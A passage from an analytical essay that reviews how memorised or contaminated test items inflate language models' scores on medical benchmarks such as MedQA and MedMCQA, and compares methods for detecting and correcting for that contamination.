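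Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores limit the comparison and that the new questions test the same standard knowledge. Their results still show that these models could score 97% without having seen the exact questions. When asked for the smallest human chromosome, the models chose 22, the traditional textbook answer, in five of the ten attempts. The revision book's answer key says 21, so the models were not reproducing the key in those attempts.

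A difference in accuracy between questions from different sources is weaker evidence of contamination if nobody has matched the questions for difficulty. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, report accuracy above 95% on multiple-choice questions from the web and lower accuracy on those from textbooks. The models may well have seen the web questions more often, but those questions could also be easier. The textbook questions may have been in the training data too.

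### An invented organ

Models can score above chance on multiple-choice questions without remembering them or knowing the medicine. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and showed only the four options, three of the larger models typically chose the correct one 40–50% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues ran a similar test on PersianMedQA, and one model scored 35.6% overall and 46.8% on medical ethics, where phrases such as "informed consent" tend to mark the right answer. On public benchmarks, some of this success could also come from having seen the options before.

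In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) ruled out earlier exposure by inventing an organ called the Glianorex. They used leading language models to write textbooks about it, in English and French, and then exam questions. The tested models averaged 64% without any training on the textbooks. Physicians scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing among four options. The researchers found that the models often relied on superficial clues and test-taking strategies.

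If altering a question removes such clues, scores will fall compared with the old version even when the model has no memory of it. The size of the effect on real exams is less certain, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have left patterns that other models recognise more easily than people do.

### Rewritten and regenerated benchmarks

Some benchmark developers rewrite public questions to try to make them new to models. For MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword each question without changing the facts. The models also replaced weak wrong options and expanded the text-only questions to ten options. Doctors then reviewed the results. Adding options makes a question harder and lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 10%, so a lower score on the new version would not by itself show that rewriting had removed a benefit from remembering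 the original.

Zuo and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing GPT-4o's responses to the original and rewritten questions. They measured how closely its reasoning matched the explanations published with the original questions and calculated the perplexity of its output.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording with the explanation (ROUGE-L) | 0.189 | 0.166 |
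| Character-level similarity to the explanation | 0.269 | 0.242 |
| Reported perplexity | 1.03 × 10²¹⁸ | 1.35 × 10²⁴⁷ |

They conclude that the risk was low to begin with and fell further after rewriting. The similarity scores are low, but the study doesn't compare them with scores for questions that GPT-4o had certainly seen or certainly not seen. The scores could also have fallen slightly because a model will probably use different words when the question does, and so match the original explanation less closely.

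The reported perplexities are too large to be ordinary per-token values. A model that chose at random among all its tokens would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, at most a few hundred thousand. The reported numbers may be the inverse probabilities of whole responses, in which case longer responses alone would increase them. It is hard to draw any conclusion from the rise without knowing how the researchers calculated the perplexities.

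These measures also do not test whether a model can still benefit from memorized questions. A reworded patient case has the same diagnosis, and earlier experiments with paraphrased training data showed that models can benefit from training on a reworded version of a question. The human baseline of 42.6% on the text questions does not help measure the effect of rewriting, because it comes from examinees who answered the originals. Zuo and colleagues argue that rewriting hardly affects human accuracy because it preserves the clinical content, but that seems doubtful for questions that now have ten options.

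Regularly replacing questions would be a more lasting solution, but few medical benchmarks seem to do this yet. A recent example is MedEvalArena, which Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* as "dynamically regenerable". It compares six leading models in a round-robin format. New questions are useful for ranking models, but a lower score on a new set does not show that a model remembers the old one unless the two sets are equally difficult. Questions written by language models also need checking for errors and for clues like those that may have helped models with the Glianorex questions.

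### Separating memory from difficulty

The missing control in most of these studies is a group of people who have seen neither version. Researchers could randomly give each doctor the original or the altered version of each question, so that nobody answers the same question twice. They would then compare the drops:

benefit of memory ≈ drop for the model − drop for the doctors

If a model's score falls by 32 points on the altered questions and doctors' scores fall by 20, memory can account for only the remaining 12 points. Testing doctors also exposes flawed questions, because they will do badly on those with a missing detail or a wrong answer key. Some of the 12 points could still be an effect of the format, since a model may avoid an option such as "None of the other answers" more than people do.

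Altering newly written questions in the same way would solve that problem. The model cannot have memorized the new questions, so any drop in its score on them comes from the alteration. The table gives an invented example.

| Questions | Original version | Altered version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 92% | 60% | 32 |
| Newly written | 84% | 56% | 28 |

Here the alteration accounts for about 28 points and memory for about four. An experimenter who tested only the public benchmark might have attributed all 32 points to memory. The new questions should match the old ones in topic, length and difficulty, which the researchers can check by having doctors answer both sets. Scores should also be well below 100%, or memory will have no room to improve them.

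This design needs many more questions than studies have used so far. The four-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 points with 68 questions in each row, as in Bedi and colleagues' experiment, and still about four points with 1,000.

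## How much exposure raises a model's reported accuracy

Models tend to score higher on items they appear to have seen, but those items may simply be easier, so the difference alone doesn't show that exposure raised the score. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured this difference on three medical benchmarks. Even if memory caused all of it, it would add only one or two percentage points to a model's score. Their method can't tell which items a model has seen, though, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Researchers avoid both problems by planting test items in the training data. In their experiments, accuracy on the planted items rose by anywhere from zero to more than 50 points, depending on how often the items appeared in training, how large the model was and how much it trained afterwards.

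### Why remembered items may just be easier

An item about a classic fact is easier to answer and probably has more copies in circulation. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are classic and half are obscure, and a model answers 95% of the classic ones and 75% of the obscure ones correctly, whether or not it has seen them. If it has seen 40% of the classic items and 10% of the obscure ones, it will score 91% on the seen items and 83% on the unseen ones. Exposure has not inflated the model's accuracy, despite the eight-point gap.

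Confounding by question difficulty could explain Med-PaLM 2's higher accuracy on overlapping MedMCQA items. It also complicates checks that remove suspect items and score the rest, as in *MedPsy*. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimated leakage at 25.2% for MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B on their set of 500 hard questions. Accuracy was lower on 200 questions they considered uncontaminated, but those questions may also have been harder.

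A model can also score lower on flagged items than on the rest. *Med42* (2024), a paper on an early medical model, flagged test items whose embeddings were very similar to those of a fine-tuning example. Removing the 73 flagged MedQA items lowered the model's score by 0.5 points, to 61.0%, while removing the 65 flagged MedMCQA items raised it by 0.6 points, to 61.5%. These figures imply that the model answered about 70% of the flagged MedQA items correctly but only about 23% of the flagged MedMCQA items, which is no better than guessing. Most of the flagged pairs were differently phrased questions about similar diseases or concepts, so the model may have learned an answer from the training question that was wrong for the test item.

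### Rebuilding a question from its answer options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that models had memorized test items by showing twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 items and asking them to write the question. The items were the 1,273 in MedQA's test split, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets. PubMedQA was unsuitable because its options are always yes, no and maybe. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each rebuilt question matched the original.

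The share of items a model could rebuild ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Models that rebuilt more items also answered more questions correctly (correlation 0.87). Exposure could produce this pattern, but so could general ability, since a model that knows more medicine should be better at both answering questions and guessing what a set of options is about.

The ultrasound question about aneuploidy shows how such a guess might work. Doctors look for all four of its options on prenatal scans as possible signs of a chromosomal abnormality, and someone who knows this could easily guess that the question asks which has the strongest association. The prompt also made guessing easier because it specified whether the options came from a licensing or an entrance exam and requested a minimal stem without invented patient details. A model could therefore rebuild a long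 MedQA item without recalling anything about the patient.

The judge seems fairly reliable. It accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases of original questions and rejected all 156 random mismatches. On a wider set of 519 pairs, which included short restatements and similar but different questions, it agreed with the raters 93.3% of the time, with 84% sensitivity and 96% specificity. However, the raters were runs of another language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The only human to check the judge was a veterinarian, who agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts, but those verdicts were on free-text answers rather than rebuilt questions.

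Supplement S13 also reports a negative control, in which a model outside the study wrote new questions to test whether the judge would reject a question about a different fact. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not ask the twelve models to rebuild new questions from their options, which would have shown how often a model succeeds without exposure. If Qwen 3.7 Plus could rebuild 25% of new questions, its 26.8% on the public ones would be little evidence of exposure, but if it could rebuild only 5%, exposure would be the most likely explanation for most of its successes.

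Two other checks in the supplement found little sign of memorization. In the first, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 accepted reconstructions. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original in any of them. The lack of such details is only weak evidence against memorization, because the prompt discouraged them. But the 107 inferable questions suggest that rebuilding an item usually requires no memory of it.

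In the second check, each model had to complete 180 longer questions after seeing only the first half of each. Naming the benchmark in the prompt barely changed the completions' average similarity to the original text, which was 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. Only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly verbatim with the name, and 4 without it. Completion tests miss most of the text a model has seen, so the models may still have seen these questions before.

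### From the accuracy gap to an inflation estimate

All twelve models were more accurate on the items they could rebuild, averaging 88.4% on those and 81.0% on the rest, a gap of 7.4 points. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options and asked for a free-text answer, the averages fell to 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap was smaller with the options shown mostly because of a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores above 80% has less room to improve. In both formats, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high for rebuilt items.

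Most correct answers came from items the models could not rebuild. Depending on the model, they correctly answered 56% to 71% of all items without being able to rebuild them, and both rebuilt and correctly answered another 7% to 25%.

The inflation identity turns the gap into an estimate if two assumptions hold: the rebuilt items are exactly the seen ones, and memory causes the whole gap. The highest rebuilding rate combined with the average gap gives

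0.268 × 7.4 ≈ 2.0 percentage points

It is better to use each model's own gap, which the supplement provides. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Items rebuilt | Accuracy on rebuilt items | Accuracy on other items | Implied inflation | Implied inflation, options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
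| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20.9% | 89.8% | 83.6% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Across all twelve models, the implied inflation is 0.9 to 1.8 points with the options shown and 1.3 to 3.8 points with them hidden.

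Memory does not appear to cause the whole gap. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing different models on the same item, which holds difficulty constant. The odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times as high for models that had rebuilt the item as for models that had not, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.43). The *p*-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.27. For a model with 88% accuracy, an odds ratio of 1.27 would add a little over two percentage points on the rebuilt items, or about 0.6 points on the whole score if a quarter of the items are rebuilt ones.

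Because this comparison holds the item constant, it cannot measure the effect of exposure that the models share. If all twelve models have trained on a widely circulated item, even those that fail to rebuild it may benefit.

Items that only the larger of a provider's two models answered correctly were 6.5 points less likely to be rebuilt than that model's items in general. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite this as supporting evidence that the larger models' advantage does not come from familiarity. The comparison adds less support than it seems to, because items that the smaller model gets wrong are harder than average, and harder items are probably also harder to rebuild.

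The other assumption, that the rebuilt items are exactly the seen ones, could make the estimate far too low. Suppose a model has seen 80% of a benchmark and answers 90% of those items correctly, compared with 80% of the unseen ones, which are equally difficult. Exposure then raises its overall accuracy by eight points, from 80% to 88%. If the model can rebuild 30% of the seen items and 15% of the unseen ones, it will score 88.9% on the rebuilt items and 87.7% on the rest. Rebuilt items are 27% of the total, so the estimate would be only 0.3 points. It is this low because most of the seen items are counted as unseen, which raises the accuracy on that group.

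An answer that matches a faulty key suggests recall, whether it comes from a model or an annotator. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 60 items that all twelve models had answered correctly and flagged none as faulty. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 3% of keys were faulty and every model recited every key, a random sample of 60 items would still contain no faulty key 16% of the time.

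### Planting test items in the training data

An experimenter can keep item difficulty from confounding the effect of exposure by choosing at random which items a model sees. The seen and unseen items are then equally difficult on average, so exposure explains any consistent difference in accuracy.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on web text that contained items from seven benchmarks. About a fifth of the items came from MMLU, which includes the medical subjects. They kept 10,000 items out of the training data and inserted 4 to 144 copies of each of various others at random points. They also removed near-duplicates so that training on one item would not help a model answer another.

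The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers). Researchers call this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model that made it well known.

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
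| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, the effect of four copies grew from 5 points for the smallest model to 20 for the largest. More training data reduced the effect. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but made no detectable difference at 15 times the optimal amount.

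Many modern models are closer to the second case, because developers train them on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Four copies added about one point, and 144 copies added 19.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and inserted test items 1 to 256 times. A single copy raised accuracy on three general benchmarks when the models trained on 100 billion tokens. That is less than the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the 8-billion-parameter model, so it had little other text to dilute the test items. With 500 billion tokens, memorisation grew more slowly with the number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter model also needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter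 model to memorise an item.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants MedQA or MedMCQA items in this way. Results for general benchmarks suggest that the number of copies would matter a great deal. A USMLE practice question that appears on one obscure page may have no measurable effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens, but a sample question copied on hundreds of websites could have a large one.

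### How later training hides the gain and brings it back

The timing of exposure also matters, because models gradually forget items they no longer see. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, and trained it on four copies of four benchmarks. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 points. They then resumed normal training, and 87% of the gain disappeared within 13% of the remaining training time.

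In the Hubble experiments, 1-billion-parameter models exposed to the test items only in the first quarter of training had not retained them at the end. Models exposed to them only in the last quarter retained more than models exposed to them throughout.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. If the learning rate *γ* and the weight decay *λ* stay constant, the share of an update that remains after *T* steps is

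remaining share = (1 − *γλ*)^*T*

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks an earlier update by 0.003%, so about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot even faster in their tests. Applying the idea to real training schedules, they estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

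These estimates offer limited reassurance for medical benchmarks, because exam questions are often added late in training. The Marin project added its medical questions in the final stage, and developers of medical models fine-tune them on exam questions after all other training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) illustrates the possible effect of late exposure. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six science and maths benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples.

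An accuracy gain from contamination can seem to disappear during pretraining and then return with further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted five copies of a maths test and a programming test early in a run of 25 billion tokens. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Both were then trained on the benchmarks' ordinary train splits, which contained no test items. After that, the contaminated models scored more than two points higher than the clean ones in most cases, and four points higher in one. Part of this difference could be chance, because the reported intervals leave out variation between training runs.

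The effect of contamination also depended on the type of later training. Contaminated models fine-tuned on worked solutions had an advantage only on the planted tests. Those trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also did somewhat better on similar tests they had not seen, so some of their gain may have been real skill.

Kocyigit and Yildirim's result matters for medicine because fine-tuning on the train splits of MedQA and MedMCQA is standard practice. A general model might show no benefit from test items that appeared early in its training, but a medical model fine-tuned from it might still score a few points higher because of them.

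### Reworded items and neighbouring items

Planted test items raise scores less when the test differs from what the model saw. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 344 million parameters on as many as 3,162 copies of a maths test that required written-out solutions. Ten copies made little difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of uncontaminated models, close to zero.

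Schaeffer and colleagues probably needed so many more copies than Bordt and colleagues because writing a whole solution from memory is much harder than recognising one of four options. Small models may also be unusually dependent on exact wording, but the Hubble results are similar. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. On a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, models that had seen items in one format did worse when those items appeared in another format than they did on unseen items.

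Fine-tuning on part of a benchmark can also raise scores on items the model has not seen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* fine-tuned a model on half of a benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and then tested it on both halves. On mystery stories that require reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On a set of logic puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model had learned something specific to each test.

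In such cases, comparing seen with unseen items underestimates inflation. For the logic puzzles, the difference between the halves is 5 points, so the inflation identity gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. But the two halves rose by 11.5 and 6.5 points, which raised the whole score by 9 points. For the mystery stories, the identity would give an inflation of about zero, while the actual inflation was about 20 points.

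Medical items are probably less alike than logic puzzles built from a single template, so I expect a smaller effect on unseen items. The Hubble models, whose pretraining data included test items without worked solutions, showed little or no improvement on unseen items from the same benchmarks. But medical question banks contain many variants of the same case, and a model fine-tuned on some variants may well improve on the others.

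### How much room a high score leaves for inflation

The models in Bordt and colleagues' experiment answered only about half of the unseen items correctly, so memory could add a lot. Current models have less to gain on medical benchmarks. The limit worked out for the MedPAIR trainees, which assumes that they answered every seen item correctly and that those items would otherwise have been no harder than the rest, applies to models too. For a reported accuracy *A* and a share *s* of items seen, it is

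largest possible inflation = *s* × (1 − *A*) / (1 − *s*)

The table applies the formula to Qwen 3.7 Plus, which scored 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA.

| Share of items seen | Largest inflation on MedQA | Largest inflation on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| 70% | 12.5 | 37.8 |

Memorization could account for at most about five points of the model's MedQA score unless the model had seen more than half of the test items. On MedMCQA, where the model makes three times as many mistakes, the same exposure could raise the score by three times as much.

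## Verbatim checks compared with other contamination tests

A verbatim test is usually right when it flags a question, but it misses most of the questions a model has seen. Looser tests find more of them but raise many more false alarms. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) trained models on some MMLU questions and left others out. One of its tests flagged at least 98% of the questions used in training, but also 25% to 41% of those left out. Which test is better depends on whether an auditor wants to remove particular questions or estimate how many the model has seen.

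### Planting questions and looking for them

Hidayat and colleagues began with questions that a model answered wrongly and found unusually hard to predict, so it had probably not seen them. They sampled 600, trained the model on a random 300 of them for ten passes, and tested all 600. They repeated this for four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue. They compared three kinds of test:

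- The semi-half test keeps the options but only the last seven words of the question. It flags the question if the model still answers correctly.
- The permutation test calculates how probable the options are in each of their 24 possible orders, and flags the question if the published order is the most probable. Two cheaper versions use half of the orders or only pairs of options.
- The n-gram test asks the model to write each option, given the question and the options before it. It flags the question if at least one of the four closely matches the original.

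The n-gram test examines only the model's output. Despite its name, it does not search the training text, so it resembles TS-Guessing more than a developer's search, and an auditor can use it on a closed model.

Hidayat and colleagues scored the tests by F1, which combines precision with recall (sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the questions were planted, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 67%. The table shows the range across the four models.

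| Test | Model runs per question | F1 on MMLU | F1 on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-half | 1 | 51–69% | 61–71% |
| Permutation, all orders | 24 | 79–85% | 78–96% |
| Permutation, half of the orders | 12 | 78–84% | 77–95% |
| Permutation, pairs of options | 12 | 83–87% | 88–97% |
| N-gram | 4 | 82–88% | 96–100% |

For three of the four models, the semi-half test did worse on MMLU than flagging every question as contaminated. The n-gram test produced no false positives on HellaSwag, where the answer options are long, but many on MMLU. Hidayat and colleagues attribute some of these to common options such as "True, False", which a model can write without having seen the question. Short options in medical questions would probably cause false positives too.

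These false alarms matter because Hidayat and colleagues then ran the n-gram test on all of MMLU. The false-alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report, and the last column applies the standard correction for a test's error rates.

| Model | Planted questions flagged | Other questions flagged | All of MMLU flagged | Corrected share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 98.7% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 7% |
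| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 37.3% | 37.9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 41.3% | 39.1% | Below zero |

Hidayat and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B as having a high risk of leakage, but the test flagged MMLU as a whole no more often than it flagged questions they had left out of their own training set. The flag rate on those questions may overstate the test's false-positive rate, because training on 300 MMLU questions could have made the models better at guessing the options of others, and some of the questions left out may have been in the original training data. Even so, a flag rate of 39% is little evidence that Qwen2.5-7B had seen MMLU.

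### What removing the flagged questions does

Hidayat and colleagues then dropped every question that at least one model was flagged on and also answered correctly. This removed 6,547 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (46.6%), and all seven models they rescored did worse. GPT-4o's score fell from 85.1% to 81.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 69.8% to 64.7%.

Removing the questions that are both flagged and answered correctly would lower scores even if the flags were random. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and half of the questions, including 40 of those 80, are flagged at random. Removing those 40 leaves 60 questions with 40 correct answers, so the score drops from 80% to 67%. When Hidayat and colleagues removed all flagged questions, whether or not the models had answered them correctly, six of the seven scores rose, with GPT-4o's reaching 87.2%. Neither method measures score inflation,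 because the flagged questions may differ from the others in difficulty.

### When the model's exposure is known

The n-gram test's high sensitivity is probably due largely to the ten passes of training. Li and colleagues found lower sensitivity in a medical comparison using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. After fine-tuning on MedQA, the model restored a missing answer option exactly for 18.8% of the questions, compared with 14.2% before. It reproduced a run of 30 tokens for 3.1%, compared with 1.7% before. The option-guessing test caught about six times as many of the seen questions as the verbatim test did, but its false-alarm rate was about eight times as high. Some of those false alarms may be correct detections, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether the original model had trained on MedQA.

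Verbatim tests also give false positives if too little text is hidden. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, gave seven models the beginnings of maths problems, including 60 recent competition problems as unseen controls. With 40% or 60% of each problem shown, no model completed a control problem exactly. With 80% shown, 8.6% of the completions were exact, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n" remained. Anand recommends hiding at least 40% of a problem and at least 15 words, but most MedMCQA questions are too short for that.

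Anand's results also suggest how a model could benefit from having seen test items without reproducing them verbatim. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in a well-known maths benchmark exactly. DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of that model completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the problems without removing the benefit of having seen them, although Anand did not test whether any benefit remained.

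*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC to work without token probabilities, so that it can be used on closed models. The test has the model predict the next token at 16 places in a text, first with the text alone and then with the text preceded by three others from the same dataset. If the added texts mostly spoil correct predictions, the model has probably seen the original text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test identified 89% of the datasets that open models had trained on, compared with 70% for CoDeC and 13% for Min-K%. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so some of this success may reflect differences in the datasets' age.

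The test worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of the positions. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had very likely seen scored about the same as material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models.

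### Three tests on MMLU

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used three methods to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for contamination with MMLU items. Which items the models had seen is unknown, so the study can show only whether the methods agree.

| Method | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web search for the question and its correct answer | 513, nine per subject | 13.8% flagged |
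| Rewording, or describing the subject indirectly | 100 others, from six subjects | Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% and 54.5% |
| TS-Guessing, with a hidden option or word | The same 513 | 72.5% flagged on average |

The contamination search covered the web, not any model's training text. It flagged a question if the top five results contained both at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer.

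The web search and TS-Guessing rank the subject areas in the same order, with science and technology the most contaminated, though one fewer flagged professional question would have changed the search's ranking. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the rewording test gives the same order too, but accuracy with indirect wording fell less in the three science subjects (by an average of 9 points) than in the two humanities subjects (11 points) or law (19.8 points).

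The web search and TS-Guessing must also disagree on at least 58.7% of the questions, since one method flags 13.8% and the other 72.5%, though Reddy M and Karmakar do not compare them question by question. Much of the difference probably comes from guessing. Part of the TS-Guessing test hides the longest word of the question, which in the ultrasound example would leave "has the highest ___ with aneuploidy". Most readers could guess "association". The study compares the models with random guessing, but it needed to compare them with their own success on new questions.

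DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It restored no hidden option or word exactly, yet 76.6% of its attempts shared at least half of their words with the hidden option. It answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, although it scored 92.6% on MedQA in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues. Long answers that the scoring program parsed incorrectly would explain this pattern more simply than the special kind of memorisation that Reddy M and Karmakar see in it.

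The study gives separate medical results only for the web search, which flagged five of nine anatomy questions and three of nine medical genetics questions. No other medical subject can have had more than two flagged questions. With only nine questions per subject, the true share of anatomy questions that would be flagged could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The rewording test included no medical subject. In the closest subject, high-school biology, the score fell by 8.3 points.

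The search engine adds its own errors. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, compared automated searches with those of people who looked for 229 questions on four search engines. With Google's results and GPT-5 as the judge, 86% of the flags were right, but the reported scores imply that the method found only about 56% of the questions people had found. Results from Tavily, the engine that Reddy M and Karmakar used, agreed with the human searches only slightly better than chance.

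### A strict test and a loose one

Suppose a benchmark has 1,273 items, as many as MedQA's test split, and a model has seen 20% of them. A strict verbatim test has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%. A looser test has 70% and 85%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for how often a positive result is right, which works for benchmark items too:

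share of flags that are right = share seen × sensitivity / share flagged

| | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Seen items flagged (of 255) | 76 | 178 |
| Unseen items flagged (of 1,018) | 10 | 153 |
| Share of all items flagged | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| Share of flags that are right | 88% | 54% |
| Seen items among those left after removal | 15% | 8% |

The strict test is better for removing items, because it removes only ten that the model has not seen. The looser test would remove 153 unseen items, and if most of these had predictable wording, the remaining benchmark could be harder or easier than the original. An auditor with plenty of items might still accept that loss, because the looser test leaves fewer seen items in the benchmark.

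Neither test's flag rate is a good estimate of the share of items the model has seen. The looser test's 26% happens to be closer to 20%, but that test would flag 15% of the items even if the model had seen none. The auditor has to correct for the known error rates, using what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the error rates are exactly right, the corrected estimate is 20% for both tests, with a standard error of 2.4 points for the strict test and 2.2 for the looser one.

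The looser test works better when sensitivity is uncertain, as it nearly always is for a closed model. If the auditor knows only that the strict test's sensitivity is between 10% and 50%, the corrected share could be anything from 12% to 64%. If the looser test's sensitivity is also uncertain by 20 points either way, the range is 15% to 31%. The looser test's specificity matters more, but an auditor can measure it on new questions. With 500 new questions, uncertainty about specificity would add an error of about 2.3 points.

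Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show that the correction is imprecise when there are too few known cases. A rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of a group of pregnant women, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error was 3.7 points. They also stress that the error rates must hold in the new setting. A specificity measured on long patient cases may not hold for one-line questions.

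A clean verbatim result also doesn't rule out exposure to reworded items. Suppose the model's training data contained all 255 items, but only as translations or thorough paraphrases, and the strict test detected none of them as copies. The test would still flag about 13 items by mistake, as it would if the training data contained none of the items. The corrected share would therefore be zero, even though the model might be able to answer a fifth of the benchmark from memory.

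*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) reports low MELD scores for a new benchmark and acknowledges this limit, calling the scores strong evidence only against verbatim leakage. Even that claim seems too strong, because the researchers compared each model's answer with the question it had just read. This comparison measures how much the model repeats its prompt, not what it remembers.

### The methods side by side

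| Method | Access needed | What counts as "seen" | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking annotators | The annotators | Items they remember | Forgetting; confusing similar cases | A few questions per item, plus invented items as a check |
| Verbatim search of training text | Training data | Long runs of identical text | Misses paraphrases and translations; matches stock phrases | A large index, then little per item |
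| Search by meaning | Training data | Text with a similar meaning | Flags different patients with the same disease | Heavy computing; people to read the matches |
| Web search | None to the model | Items that are online | Misses pages behind logins; cannot show training | One search and one check per item |
| Completing a question | Model's answers | Wording the model can recite | Misses most seen items; short endings are guessable | One run per item |
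| Picking the original wording | Model's answers | Wording the model recognises | Natural phrasing gives the original away | Paraphrases and several runs per item |
| Guessing a missing option or word | Model's answers | Details the model can supply | Medical knowledge makes guessing easy | One to four runs per item |
| Word-probability tests | Token probabilities; often unseen items too | Unusually predictable text | Confuses style with exposure; misses weak signals | Little computing, but matched items are scarce |
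| Altered questions | Model's answers | Memory that the change makes useless | A harder format looks like memory | Clinicians to check items; doctors for comparison |
| Later or new questions | Model's answers | Memory that helps only on public items | The two sets may differ in difficulty | Hundreds of new or recent items |

### Auditing a closed model

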